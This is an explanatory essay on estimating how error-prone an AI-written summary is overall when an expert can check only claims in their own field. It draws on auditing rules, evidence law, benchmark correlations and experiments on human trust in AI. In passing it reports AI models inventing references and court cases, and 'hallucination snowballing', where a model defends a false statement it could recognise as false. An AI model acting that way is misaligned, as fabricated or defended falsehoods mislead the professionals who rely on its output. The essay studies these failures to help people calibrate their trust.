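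Under the international auditing standard, auditors who can't check an item because the paperwork is missing must count it as an error. They may dismiss an error as a one-off only in "extremely rare circumstances" and after extra work to show that it doesn't affect the rest of the accounts. The second rule is worth copying because an expert who likes an AI system may be too quick to call an error a fluke.

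Both standards still allow haphazard selection, although IAASA rules it out for statistical sampling. Given the experiments on how people pick items, an expert has little reason to pick details haphazardly when a random number generator is free.

Auditors can't find missing entries by checking the recorded ones. As the PCAOB points out, to find purchases that a company failed to record as debts, an auditor might look at the payments it made afterward. An expert who wants to estimate how often AI summaries leave out something important should likewise start from the source documents, list the main points in each, pick some of those points at random, and check whether the summaries include them.

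## What do errors on checked details say about the rest?

Random sampling covers only the claims that someone can check. An expert usually wants to know about the other claims too, which are about different subjects and are often different kinds of claims.

Suppose the cardiologist gets a longer summary of the heart failure report, with 40 claims. The cardiologist checks all 12 claims about heart trials and finds two wrong, but doesn't know enough to check the other 28. Of these, 12 are about kidney medicine, 10 are about drug prices and 6 are about the regulator's plans.

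### What the checks leave open

The summary has two errors in 40 claims, or 5%, if the 28 unchecked claims are all correct, and 30 errors, or 75%, if they are all wrong. The 12 checks can't rule out any error rate in between.

Checking more claims about heart trials won't do much to narrow the range of possible overall error rates. Suppose the cardiologist goes through 100 summaries like this one and finds 200 errors in 1,200 claims about heart trials. They then know the system's error rate on heart trials to within about 2 percentage points. But 2,800 of the 4,000 claims in those summaries are still unchecked, so the overall error rate could still be anywhere from 5% to 75%. That range is 70 points wide because 70% of the claims are unchecked, and only checking other kinds of claims will shrink it.

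These bounds hold without any assumptions about the unchecked claims, so they are useful when they are enough to decide whether to accept the summary. Someone who can't accept a summary with more than 4% of its claims wrong can already reject this one.

Most decisions need an assumption. Let *k* be the error rate of the unchecked claims divided by that of the checked ones, which is 2/12, or about 17%. Since 30% of the claims are checked and 70% are not,

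overall error rate = 2/12 × (0.3 + 0.7*k*)

| Unchecked claims are wrong | *k* | Errors among the 28 | Overall error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0 | 0 | 5% |
| Half as often as checked ones | 0.5 | 2.3 | 11% |
| Equally often | 1 | 4.7 | 17% |
| Twice as often | 2 | 9.3 | 28% |
| Always | 6 | 28 | 75% |

Trying out different assumptions like this is called sensitivity analysis. If the cardiologist assumes that the unchecked claims err between half and twice as often as the checked ones, the overall error rate is between about 11% and 28%.

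The calculation can also start from the error rate the hospital will tolerate. Suppose that is 20% overall. The summary exceeds that limit if *k* is more than about 1.3, so the cardiologist only has to decide whether the system is likely to be more than about 1.3 times as error-prone on kidneys, prices and regulators as on heart trials. That is still hard to judge, but it is a much narrower question than whether to trust the summary.

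The range of 11% to 28% is too narrow because it is calculated as if 17% were the system's exact error rate on heart trials. With only 12 checks, the true rate could be anywhere from about 5% to 45%. Allowing for this uncertainty as well widens the range to roughly 7% to 68%, which is hardly more informative than assuming nothing.

### How far one field should move the estimate for another

A guess about *k* can be improved by looking at other AI systems. Suppose that systems of this kind get 5% of details wrong on average, in cardiology and in other fields alike. After a great many checks, the cardiologist finds that this system gets 15% wrong in cardiology. The best estimate for another field is then

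expected rate = average + *r* × (observed rate − average)

Here *r* is the correlation, across systems, between error rates in the two fields. If *r* is 0, a system's error rate in cardiology doesn't help predict its error rate in the other field. If *r* is 1, a system whose error rate is 10 points above average in one field is also 10 points above average in the other.

| *r* | Expected error rate in the other fields | Expected errors among the 28 | Overall rate, with the two known errors |
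|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 1.4 | 8.5% |
| 0.5 | 10% | 2.8 | 12% |
| 1 | 15% | 4.2 | 15.5% |

The formula assumes that the relationship is linear, that the average is known, and that both the average and the variation between systems are the same in the two fields. If the average for kidney medicine were 8% and systems differed twice as much there, the expected rate at *r* = 0.5 would be 8% + 0.5 × 2 × 10%, or 18%, which is higher than the system's rate in cardiology.

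The most important simplification is treating the observed rate as exact. A system can do badly on 12 details by chance, so a small check should move the estimate much less than the table implies. Suppose true error rates in cardiology typically differ between systems by about 4 points. Chance alone makes the rate observed on 12 details vary by more than 6 points, so only about 30% of the variation in such results reflects real differences between systems. The cardiologist should multiply *r* by that 30%. With *r* at 0.5, finding two errors in 12 should then raise the estimate for kidney medicine from 5% to a little under 7%. With 400 checks, about 93% of the variation would be real, so the formula would need almost no adjustment. More checks in cardiology therefore make the result more informative about kidney medicine, but only up to the limit set by *r*.

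### Arguments for a high or a low *r*

The best reason to let an error on one subject raise doubts about the others is that the same model, with the same training and instructions, wrote the whole summary. A newspaper reader who finds an error in one story can still trust the foreign pages because a different reporter wrote them. The cardiologist doesn't have that reason to trust the sentence about the regulator, since the model that wrote it also wrote the sentence about the trial.

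What the writer claims to be good at also matters. A history teacher who gets vaccines wrong may still be excellent on the French Revolution, because nobody expects them to know about vaccines. Newspapers and general-purpose AI systems offer to cover everything, so an error in one subject is a better reason to doubt them in another.

The kind of error should affect the estimate too. If the system wrote 421 patients instead of 412, it could also transpose digits in a table of drug prices. If it misunderstood how diuretics work, that casts more doubt on the 12 claims about kidneys than on the 10 about prices. An invented trial is probably the worst sign, because the system may also have invented other details it lacked.

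On the other hand, a summary with one author can still repeat mistakes made by many people. Different people probably wrote the report's chapters on trials and on prices, and the system may have accurately copied both wrong numbers from one carelessly written chapter. Journalists can also repeat flaws in their sources. *Is the Gell-Mann effect overrated?*, the essay defending the press against Crichton, cites a 2012 study of news coverage of 41 randomized trials. The coverage of 21 of them contained "spin", mainly of the same type as in the press release and the abstract. An expert who blamed the journalists for all of it would be too pessimistic about their other stories.

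Subjects also differ in difficulty. The essay's researcher found *The New York Times* accurate on hyperbolic geometry, but the piece was an explainer based on an academic group's work. In the discussion below the essay, someone who works on AI research replied that popular articles about that field misrepresent it horribly. The researcher then looked up some newspaper headlines about robots and found most of them reasonable. Both could be right about their own fields, which would make it hard to generalize from either.

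A system can copy names and numbers from its source but has to compose an interpretation. Copying is easier, so checking names and numbers may make the rest of a summary look better than it is. This argument holds only when the system has a source to copy from. *FactNet* (2026) tested models on simple factual questions with nothing to consult. GPT-4o did worst on dates and on relations between people or things. Among the models' wrong answers, 34% confused similar entities, 28% substituted one date for another (such as a date of death for a date of birth) and 24% gave a wrong value in the right unit. Such details are often the weak point when a model works from memory.

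### "False in one thing, false in everything"

Courts have mostly refused to take Crichton's maxim *falsus in uno, falsus in omnibus* literally. Doing so would require the cardiologist to treat all 28 unchecked claims as false, which is the 75% end of the range.

The usual restriction is that the witness must have lied. In *Childs v. State*, an Alabama case from 1884, the court objected to telling jurors that they could discard all of a witness's evidence because part of it was false. It quoted an earlier ruling that the falsehood must be deliberate, because a mere mistake "affects only the character of the witness for accuracy". The Ninth Circuit, a US federal appeals court, gave the same reason in *Li v. Eric Holder Jr* (2013). A witness who makes a mistake can still be believable, but one who knowingly lies about something important is likely to be lying about other things.

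Even a lie doesn't require us to reject everything else a person says. Just Security's *Credibility of Witnesses* (2024), a jury instruction proposed for a New York criminal case, lets jurors decide whether to reject all the testimony of a witness who intentionally testified falsely about a material fact.

Fleszar (2017) explains in *Finding Firm Ground*, a Justice Department newsletter article, that American courts still disagree about the maxim in asylum cases. The First Circuit has applied it with few apparent limits. The Seventh Circuit has been reluctant to apply it and has said that a judge can't reject otherwise persuasive testimony over a misspelling in the application. The Second Circuit listed several exceptions, including one for applicants who had no reason to know that their evidence was false and one for evidence that has independent support.

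John Henry Wigmore, a leading American scholar of evidence law, called the maxim "in itself worthless", partly because jurors were free to disbelieve a witness anyway. Respectful Insolence's *A crank's favorite gambit* (2006) accepts it for witnesses but objects to using it in science and history. Holocaust deniers, for example, look for one faulty piece of testimony and use it to dismiss all the rest.

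The legal reasoning transfers poorly to AI summaries, because a wrong patient number is usually more like a mistake than a lie. But the Alabama court's distinction is helpful, because a mistake does affect a witness's "character for accuracy", and the cardiologist wants to know how accurate the summary is. So the two errors count against the other 28 claims to some degree, and *r* is one way to express how much. The exception for independent support also applies to summaries. If the cardiologist finds one of the drug prices in an official list, the errors about trials are no reason to doubt that price.

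### Judging by track record

In *Experts*, the philosopher Goldman (2001) considered the similar problem of how a layperson can decide which of two disagreeing experts to believe. He listed five kinds of evidence: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, assessments of their expertise (including credentials), signs of bias, and track records. He thought track records might be the best of these.

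Goldman argues that a layperson can tell whether an expert has been right in the past without having the expert's knowledge, because a claim the layperson can't check at one time may be easy to check at another. Hardly anyone in 2001 could work out whether there would be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on April 22, 2130, but anyone standing there that day will be able to see whether there is one. A layperson can likewise see whether a car runs again after a mechanic repairs it. People who keep getting such things right, when there are many possible wrong answers, must know something the layperson doesn't.

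The cardiologist could do this with the six claims about the regulator. If one claim is that the regulator will rule on a drug in March, the cardiologist can check in April whether it did. After a year of such checks, they would have a record of the summaries' accuracy in a field where they have no expertise.

However, this supports a narrower inference than Crichton's. In Goldman's examples, the track record comes from the same field as the new question. He doesn't argue that an astronomer who predicts eclipses should be trusted on unrelated subjects. The claims that become easy to check may also not be typical of their field. For example, a regulator's decision date is much simpler than its reasoning. Goldman also concedes that laypeople can only occasionally find out an expert's track record, and a juror can't research one during a trial. With AI, a new model may have replaced the old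 one by the time the record is long enough to be useful.

### Are systems that do badly in one subject bad in others?

The best available evidence on *r* comes from benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing models. Models that do well on one usually do well on others. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analyzed the scores of 156 models on 10 benchmarks and found that a single factor, a kind of general ability, accounted for 75% of the variation, which implies a correlation of very roughly 0.75 between a typical pair of benchmarks. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes an earlier study of 29 models in which the average correlation between tasks was 0.56.

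If those figures applied to error rates in summaries, a system with 15% errors in cardiology, against an average of 5%, would have an expected rate of about 11% to 12.5% in another field. The cardiologist should therefore expect more than half of the excess over the average to carry over.

But these correlations are probably too high for this purpose, because a collection of 156 models includes weak and strong ones, and a weak model is worse at nearly everything. Shoe size and vocabulary are strongly correlated among children aged 3 to 15, but hardly at all among ten-year-olds. Choosing between this year's three or four best systems is like comparing ten-year-olds, so differences in one subject may be a much poorer guide to differences in another than the correlations suggest.

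Models' performance in some pairs of subjects may also be only weakly related. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), one factor accounted for 90% of the variation in 19 models' scores on five benchmarks. Yet the correlation between a programming test and a test of difficult general knowledge was only 0.04. The study's correlations were based on as few as five models, so this one could easily be due to chance.

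Benchmark scores measure how often a model is right, but in a summary it also matters what the model does when it lacks the information. *AA-Omniscience* (2025) tested factual knowledge and allowed models to decline to answer. Grok 4 and GPT-5 both got 39% of the questions right. Grok 4 gave wrong answers to 64% of the remaining questions and GPT-5 to 81%, and they declined the rest. So although the two models got the same share right, about 39% of all Grok 4's responses were false, compared with 49% of GPT-5's.

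Even a perfect correlation wouldn't mean equal error rates in every subject, because some subjects are harder for all systems. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) asked models for academic references and measured how many they made up:

| Field | Fabricated references |
|---|---|
| Language processing and AI | 26.6% |
| Biomedical research | 39.4% |
| Climate and environmental science | 41.8% |
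| Structural engineering | 50.1% |

The highest rate is almost twice the lowest, so "between half and twice as often" seems a sensible range for *k*, at least for this task. Differences in real use may be larger. *Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions* (2025) grouped users' conversations by topic and found hallucinations in 60% of those about dates and calendars, 36% of those about health, 28% of those about finance and none of those about philosophy and legal concepts. However, some of the groups may have been tiny, and the 60% could be three conversations out of five.

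Estimating *k* from a cardiology rate in one benchmark and a finance rate in another would be a mistake. Benchmarks define hallucination differently, and *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (2026) warns that their results may therefore not be directly comparable.

### Does one error lead to another?

Errors may cluster because some summaries are harder to write than others, or because an early error causes later ones. In the second case, the two errors the cardiologist found would be more alarming, especially if they came near the beginning of the summary.

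An AI model writes text piece by piece, and everything it has written influences what comes next. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues on theoretical grounds that a small error therefore makes further errors more likely. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) describes earlier research on "hallucination snowballing", in which a model makes a false statement and then defends it, although it could identify the statement as false if given that statement alone.

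*Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv, 2026) tested more than 50 models on long tasks with only one correct answer, such as multiplying matrices or translating a DNA sequence letter by letter, so that a program could mark every item. When 15% of the items so far were wrong, the next one was right only about half the time.

That could just mean that hard tasks produce many errors. So the researchers took the models' DNA answers, introduced or corrected errors in earlier letters, and had the models regenerate a later letter. Introducing errors made the later letter more likely to be wrong, and correcting errors made it less likely to be wrong, though the effect was smaller. The accuracy of the whole answer so far mattered about twice as much as the accuracy of the last ten letters.

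In prose, the effect seems to be much weaker. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, had GPT-4o write short biographies of 183 people. An error made the next fact slightly more likely to be wrong (a correlation of about 0.1) but had no measurable effect on facts after that one. They also planted an error in the first sentence, such as a wrong date of birth for Harrison Ford, and let the model continue. The share of correct facts fell only from 92.0% to 91.5% in the second sentence, and rose slightly across all the text after the first sentence.

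These results can be reconciled because details are more closely linked in some tasks than in others. In a long DNA translation, the model must keep its place to get each letter right. Amit and colleagues also compared answers with the key position by position, so a model that skipped one letter could get all the later ones marked wrong. By contrast, Harrison Ford's date of birth has little to do with which films he made.

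A summary of a report is probably closer to a biography. If the system misreads which drug a trial tested, that may spoil several claims about the trial, but it is unlikely to affect a drug price given elsewhere in the summary. Arabic answers in *HalluTruthQA-4K* (2026) are consistent with this. The 1,789 faulty answers contained 2,419 errors, about 1.4 each, and many were plausible apart from a single error.

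Some summaries may still have higher error rates than others. Zhao and colleagues measured the correlation within each biography, relative to that biography's own error rate. If the model got 30% of the facts wrong about an obscure poet and 2% wrong about Harrison Ford, the measure would remove that difference. For the cardiologist, the two errors are therefore weak evidence that errors spread through the text, but they may still be a sign that this report was difficult to summarize.

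### Position, length and obscurity

The checked claims may also come from different parts of the summary than the rest. In *Hallucinate at the Last in Long Response Generation*, Yang, Yoon and colleagues (2025) had four models summarize long documents and used software to score how well the source supported each part of a summary. Support was usually weakest at the end for three of the models, but not for the fourth, Mistral. In long summaries of Wikipedia articles of about 5,000 words, a small Llama model's score fell from 0.76 in the first fifth to 0.61 in the last.

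In a comparison on news articles, scores for Llama's summaries were lowest at the end, while scores for human-written summaries dipped in the middle and recovered. This suggests that Llama's drop isn't simply due to summaries ending with minor points that are harder to get right. Llama paid much more attention to its own earlier text when writing its last sentences than it had at the beginning, and Mistral didn't. Summarizing the source in sections and then merging the results cut the gap between the last fifth and the rest from about 10 points to 2. These models were small and are now old, so the effect may well be smaller in current systems.

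The length of the source made little difference. The Llama model's long summaries were 83% faithful for sources of about 600 words and 87% faithful for sources eight times as long, with no clear trend in between. The study didn't test anything as long as a 200-page report, so this finding may not apply to one.

The length of the answer matters more. GPT-4o's biographies were 94.5% accurate when Zhao and colleagues asked for 100 words and 90.5% when they asked for 500. The researchers conclude that the model gives its most reliable facts first and gradually runs out of them. A system summarizing a supplied report has less need to rely on memory, but it may do so when it adds background.

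The obscurity of the subject may also affect how many errors a model makes. In the study of made-up references, the ranking of fields roughly follows how much of their literature is freely available online. The study's explanation is that models do better on subjects that appear often in their training data, which is plausible but unproven with only four fields. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) gives theoretical support for part of this explanation. Models rarely misspell words, because spelling follows patterns, but they make errors where facts follow no pattern, even if the training data contains no mistakes.

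Experts tend to recognize the famous facts in their field, so the details they check are probably easier than average for the system to get right. But some are harder than average. A specialist may be the only reader who knows about a trial with 40 patients, and in *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors*, one scholar caught a faulty reference by noticing errors in their own name. The other experts rarely caught false citation details.

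For the cardiologist, most of this suggests a *k* above 1. The 12 claims were about well-known trials, and a summary of a heart failure report probably begins with those trials and leaves the regulator's plans for the end. I expect the true rate to be in the upper part of the range from 11% to 28%, though this is a judgment rather than a calculation.

### Narrowing the gap

The simplest remedy is to find more experts. Suppose a kidney specialist checks the 12 claims about kidneys and finds one wrong. There are now three errors in 24 checked claims, so the overall error rate must be between 7.5% and 47.5%. If a health economist then finds no errors in the 10 claims about prices, only the claims about the regulator's plans remain unchecked, and the range shrinks to between 7.5% and 22.5%.

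| Who has checked | Claims checked | Errors found | Possible overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cardiologist | 12 | 2 | 5–75% |
| And kidney specialist | 24 | 3 | 7.5–47.5% |
| And health economist | 34 | 3 | 7.5–22.5% |

An hour of the kidney specialist's time is far more useful here than another hour of the cardiologist's. A hospital that uses many summaries wouldn't need all three experts every time. The experts could check one batch together, calculate the ratios between the fields' error rates, and use those ratios for later summaries by the same system.

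A second AI system could check the 28 claims instead, but its approval is useful only if it accepts true claims more often than false ones. Goldman makes a similar point about experts who agree with each other. A guru's followers add no evidence for the guru's opinion, because they would repeat it whether it was true or false. Likewise, if the second system accepts 90% of the summary's true claims and 90% of its false ones, its approval is no evidence that a claim is true. If it accepts 90% of the true ones and 30% of the false ones, its approval triples the odds that a claim is true. An expert can estimate these rates by trying the second system on claims they can check themselves, though its record on those may not carry over to the rest either.

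Asking the original system to identify its least certain claims may not help much. Amit and colleagues compared the probabilities that models assigned to their own output with the errors in it. Within a single long answer, many models ranked a correct item above a wrong one only 45% to 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Giving the cardiologist the original report is easier and more useful. They don't need to know anything about drug prices to see that the report has $4,100 where the summary has $1,400. Most of the 28 claims become checkable, so the cardiologist can pick 10 of them at random. If one of the 10 is wrong, the estimated error rate is 10% for all 28 claims and (2 + 2.8)/40, or 12%, for the whole summary. The estimates are still rough, but the remaining uncertainty is ordinary sampling error, which more checks reduce.

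Checking a summary against the report measures faithfulness, not truth, because the report can't confirm that its own prices are right. Some claims also take expertise to compare with a source. A cardiologist may think a summary's description of a kidney finding matches the source, while a kidney specialist would think it's wrong.

A more thorough approach is to test the system on documents in which every claim is already known. Google DeepMind (2024) built a benchmark of 1,719 tasks based on supplied documents of up to about 20,000 words, from fields including finance, medicine and law. It keeps half of the tasks private because they might otherwise end up in models' training data. Invented documents avoid that problem, since nobody can have published the answers. *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* (2026) builds its test around a "coherent simulated universe".

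The hospital could write a few fictional reports about heart trials, kidney medicine, drug prices and regulators, list every fact in them, and have the system summarize them. The hospital would then know the error rate in every field, including those where it has no expert. Invented reports are likely to be tidier than real ones, so these rates may be too low, but the ratio between fields should be less affected. If the system erred between 1.2 and 1.8 times as often on the other subjects as on heart trials in these tests, the cardiologist could replace the guess of 0.5 to 2 with that range, and the estimate for the original summary would narrow from 11–28% to about 19–26%.

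## Do people draw the right conclusion from the errors they notice?

A cardiologist who finds errors in an AI summary's claims about heart trials should trust the rest of the summary somewhat less. Crichton thought readers don't make this adjustment. Researchers have measured how people react to errors in newspapers and in AI answers.

### Trust in the story and trust in the newspaper

Surveys of news sources come closest to testing Crichton's idea, because each source was an expert on one story. Sources marked errors and rated the credibility of the story and the newspaper. Porlezza and colleagues report how these ratings correlated with the errors.

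| | US, story | US, newspaper | Swiss, story | Swiss, newspaper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of factual errors | −0.449 | −0.236 | −0.230 | −0.167 |
| Number of factual and subjective errors | −0.581 | −0.326 | −0.310 | −0.237 |
| Average severity of all errors | −0.544 | −0.363 | −0.421 | −0.394 |

In the American survey, a source who marked one standard deviation more factual errors than average tended to rate the story 0.45 standard deviations lower and the newspaper 0.24 lower. Any Gell-Mann amnesia among these sources was therefore only partial.

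These correlations can't show that the errors lowered the ratings. The same people reported the errors and gave the ratings, and someone who already disliked the newspaper may have looked harder for mistakes.

The weaker correlation for the newspaper doesn't prove that sources generalized too little, either. Many had probably read the paper for years, so one more story should not have changed their opinion of it much. Suppose a reader thinks a newspaper is equally likely to be careful, with errors in 30% of its stories, or careless, with errors in 60%. The reader expects an error in 45% of stories. Finding an error in one story makes the newspaper twice as likely to be careless as careful, but raises the expected rate only to 50%.

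How much an error reveals about the rest of a newspaper also depends on what caused it. In both countries, sources most often blamed errors on the reporter not understanding the subject, which is stronger evidence about that reporter than about the newspaper. They blamed deadline pressure, which probably affects the whole paper, for 19% of the flawed American stories and 23% of the Swiss ones.

American sources still gave their newspapers an average credibility rating of 5.1 out of 7, and only 3% said they would be reluctant to act as a source again. That average includes the 39% of sources who found no errors. Swiss sources found more errors but gave a higher rating, 5.5. But when they considered the errors serious, their trust in the newspaper suffered almost as much as their trust in the story.

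The partial adjustment looks reasonable, but nobody can check whether it's the right size, because points of credibility can't be converted into an expected error rate. The researchers also didn't ask sources about the foreign pages, so the surveys don't test Crichton's claim that readers who notice errors in a story on a subject they know go on to trust the paper's coverage of other subjects.

### Learning from one AI answer

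Experiments on AI can measure this more directly. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024), participants recruited online estimated how likely an unnamed AI model was to answer a question correctly. They then saw how the model had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 of these judgments on questions from 79 tasks, in subjects from chemistry to moral philosophy.

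When the researchers paired questions at random, most answers didn't change participants' estimates. They then had a program look for pairs more likely to change the estimates, so the full collection overstates how often people generalize.

People who ignore a single wrong answer are close to right. Suppose AI models answer 80% of questions correctly on average, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points between models. One wrong answer should then lower a model's expected accuracy in the same subject from 80% to 75%. If the correlation between subjects is 0.5, its expected accuracy in another subject should fall by only 2.5 points, so many people would reasonably leave that estimate unchanged.

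A right answer should matter even less, because people expected it. In this example, it would raise the model's expected accuracy in the same subject by just over 1 point. Participants seem to have correctly reacted less to right answers than to wrong ones. A program trained on their judgments gave them an average 46% chance of changing an estimate after a wrong answer and a 32% chance after a right one.

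People may still expect too much of strong models. Vafa and colleagues used the program's predictions to compare eight models. GPT-4 matched users' expectations best if they relied on a model whenever they were at least 50% confident in it, but worst if they required 99% confidence, because people had become too sure of it. However, the models' scores at the 99% threshold ranged only from 0.379 to 0.392, and all eight models are now old.

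In a small additional test, participants judged human and AI answers to chemistry and logic questions. Their predictions were more accurate for people. Participants didn't know which answers came from AI, so the most likely explanation is that human successes and failures follow a more familiar pattern.

He, Shorrer and Xia (2026) found something similar for economic choices, such as how much risk to take, in *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment*. Participants predicted what GPT-4o would choose on behalf of a user. In every problem, their average prediction was closer to what people chose than to what GPT-4o chose. They predicted other people's choices much more accurately than GPT-4o's, and those with more experience of AI were no better at predicting GPT-4o's choices.

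### Expecting one general ability

People may generalize too much if they assume that an AI system is about equally good at everything. In *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI*, Kelly, Kumar and colleagues (2023) had 203 online workers answer 16 sets of 12 trivia questions about art history, video games, cities and math. After each set, the workers estimated their own score and that of a partner, either another person or an AI system. Two-thirds of them then saw both actual scores.

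Workers who got no feedback expected an AI partner to beat them by 3.0 points out of 12 and a human partner to beat them by 0.8. Feedback reduced this difference, but after 15 rounds workers still rated accurate AI partners about 0.6 points above equally good human partners.

Workers learned that their partners were better at some topics than others. But they expected an AI partner's scores in different topics to be much more closely related than a person's, even after seeing that this wasn't so. For example, when the AI partner did badly overall, workers lowered their estimates for all four topics after the first round, although they had been underestimating its scores in math and video games.

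Kelly and colleagues call this a "general intelligence" bias. The AI partner was unusual, though, because the researchers chose a model separately for each topic to match the human partners' scores, so a worker's "AI system" could be several models combined. Benchmark scores suggest that a single real model's abilities may well be more closely related. So the workers' assumption could be fairly sensible for real systems, although they were slow to drop it when the evidence contradicted it.

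### Easy mistakes and hard ones

People also judge an AI error by how hard the task would be for a person. Dreyfuss and Raux (2024) call this "human projection" in *Human Learning about AI*. A math teacher who sees a student fail at simple addition can infer that the student will struggle with algebra, but the same inference may be wrong for an AI system.

In one study, researchers gave 414 school math problems to people and to ChatGPT 3.5. People got 67% right and ChatGPT got 82%, but ChatGPT did no better on the problems people found easy than on the ones they found hard. The researchers asked 222 participants to predict whether a randomly chosen person would solve a problem, and 911 to predict whether ChatGPT would. For every 10 percentage point increase in the share of people who failed a problem, participants' estimates of the chance of success fell by about 6.5 points for a person and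 3.2 points for ChatGPT. Participants also lost more confidence in ChatGPT when it failed an easy problem than when it failed a hard one.

In another experiment, participants made 60 choices between a person and an AI system and learned each time whether their choice had succeeded. The person succeeded on 78% of one set of problems and 23% of the other, while the AI succeeded on 66% of both, so the best policy was to choose the person for the first set and the AI for the second. But 34% of participants ended up choosing the AI for everything. When the researchers described the AI as a "black box", without a name or humanlike behavior, only 15% did.

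Dreyfuss and Raux also showed 905 current or expecting parents real mistakes by a parenting chatbot. These answers were all equally useless, but some were less reasonable than others. If a parent asks which car seat to buy, advice on where to install one is a more reasonable mistake than a recommendation for baby food. Of those who saw the more reasonable mistakes, 49% chose a link to the chatbot over a link to parenting articles, compared with 39% of those who saw the stranger ones. The researchers consider this an overreaction because most of the chatbot's answers overall were very useful. But participants saw only its failures, so they had little chance to learn that.

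### The April 2026 experiment

A later experiment gave less support to the idea that easy mistakes do more damage. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) recruited 577 US adults and preregistered their hypotheses. Each participant watched an AI tool attempt ten diagrams, from a simple chain of three boxes to more complex ones with branches. The tool failed on one, three or five of them. In three of the six groups, it failed on the simplest diagrams, and in the other three, it failed on the most complex.

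Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, writing the instructions themselves. A successful diagram earned 50 cents. The computer drew a random price, and participants whose bid was at least that high paid that price and used the tool. Under this rule, participants do best by bidding what they think the chance is worth. Someone who thinks the tool will succeed half the time, and doesn't mind risk, should bid 25 cents.

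| Hypothesis | Result | Supported? |
|---|---|---|
| H1: More errors lower bids | Average bids of 27, 24 and 21 cents after one, three and five errors | Yes |
| H2: Errors on easy diagrams lower bids more than errors on hard ones | 23 cents after easy errors and 25 after hard ones (p = 0.16) | No |
| H3: This difference is larger after several errors than after one | About 1 cent after several errors and 2 cents after one (p = 0.73) | No |
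| H4a: Bids after three easy errors are less than 5 cents above bids after five hard ones | Significantly below the 5-cent limit (p = 0.016) | Yes |
| H4b: Bids after one easy error are less than 5 cents above bids after three hard ones | About 2 cents above, narrowly missing significance (p = 0.050) | No |

The researchers intended H4 to test whether making errors on easy diagrams is at least as bad as making two more errors on hard ones. But two extra errors lowered bids by only 2 or 3 cents, so H4a could be true even if easy and hard errors counted the same.

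The negative result for H2 isn't conclusive. The data are compatible with easy errors lowering bids by roughly 3 cents more than hard ones, which is as much as two extra errors lowered them. Participants' general expectations of AI also fell significantly more after easy errors. In an unplanned analysis, people who rarely or never read or watched anything about AI bid less after five easy errors than after five hard ones.

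Anthis and colleagues suggest that people can accept an unfamiliar pattern of errors if it is clear. Calculators are superhuman at arithmetic and can't hold a conversation, but we rely on them because we know what to expect. Participants in their study saw ten examples in order of difficulty, or in reverse order, while those who judged ChatGPT's math learned about only one other problem. That may explain why the results differ, but the 34% who chose the AI for everything had seen many results and still missed the pattern.

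Participants may also have reacted too little to the number of errors. Success rates of 90%, 70% and 50%, taken at face value, justify bids of about 45, 35 and 25 cents. That is a fall of 20 cents, but actual bids fell by only about 6 cents. This may be partly because ten examples are a small sample and participants doubted their own instructions. This is still the best evidence here that people generalize too little, but it comes from a single kind of task.

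### Warnings about errors

If people forget about errors, reminding them should help. Scientific American's *AI keeps inventing fake cases. Lawyers keep citing them* describes a study in which Boston University researchers warned students that ChatGPT tends to summarize academic sources inaccurately and struggles with complex math, then had them use it for both kinds of task. The warning made students significantly more likely to check the source summaries, but they rarely checked the math, and the warning had no significant effect on that.

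Some students told the researchers that they already trusted AI's mathematical abilities, and some said they had too little time to check. Chi B. Vu, one of the researchers, said that "competing pressures and trust in certain tasks" had overridden the warning. The warning mentioned math, so the students didn't simply fail to apply a lesson about summaries to another subject. They may have been right to trust AI with math, since AI systems have become very good at it.

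A warning can also reduce trust in AI without protecting people from a particular false text. *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* (Spearing, Gile and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments with 1,223 participants. A warning lowered their general trust in AI-generated information but didn't significantly reduce a misleading article's influence on their reasoning. Similarly, Crichton's reader may agree that newspapers are unreliable and still believe the page in front of them. In 2009, 63% of Americans told the Pew Research Center that news stories were often inaccurate, but presumably most of them still believed much of what they read.

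Warnings sometimes work better. In *Generative Artificial Intelligence and Misinformation Acceptance* (2025), an experiment with 208 Korean adults, a warning about AI hallucinations made people less likely to accept false AI-generated statements.

### Do experts do any better?

Nearly all the evidence on AI comes from laypeople: online workers, students, parents and members of the public. Kelly and colleagues note that their workers didn't necessarily know much about the task or about AI. The news sources were experts on the newspaper stories they judged, but they weren't judging AI.

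Court cases involving lawyers provide some discouraging evidence about professionals. The Alabama Supreme Court sanctioned a lawyer whose filings cited cases that AI had invented. After learning of one invented case, he promised that it wouldn't happen again, then cited more of them in the next sentence. A database of court decisions about AI errors lists more than 1,400 cases, including some involving people who represented themselves. It can't show how common such lapses are, because lawyers who learned from their first mistake don't appear in it a second time.

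People can also draw the right conclusion from an error outside their own field. *Impacts of generative AI skill development on academic adaptation and learning outcomes* (2026) describes a university student who accepted a wrong AI answer about an unfamiliar area of tax law. The student concluded that judging AI answers depends on knowing the field.

Together, the experiments suggest that people generalize from errors to the wrong things more than they generalize too little or too much. They often adjust their trust by a defensible amount, but they interpret an error as if a person had made it. A cardiologist who does the same may lose faith in a summary that says the heart has three chambers and forgive one that gives a plausible but wrong number of patients. But the wrong number could be the better reason to doubt the drug prices if the system often miscopies figures.

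Expertise might help people draw the right conclusion, because a cardiologist can tell a careless slip from a real misunderstanding. But a cardiologist also knows which mistakes no medical student would make, and may read too much into them. An experiment could test this by giving cardiologists summaries with different planted errors about heart trials, asking them what share of the summaries' claims about drug prices are wrong, and comparing their answers with the system's actual error rate on prices.
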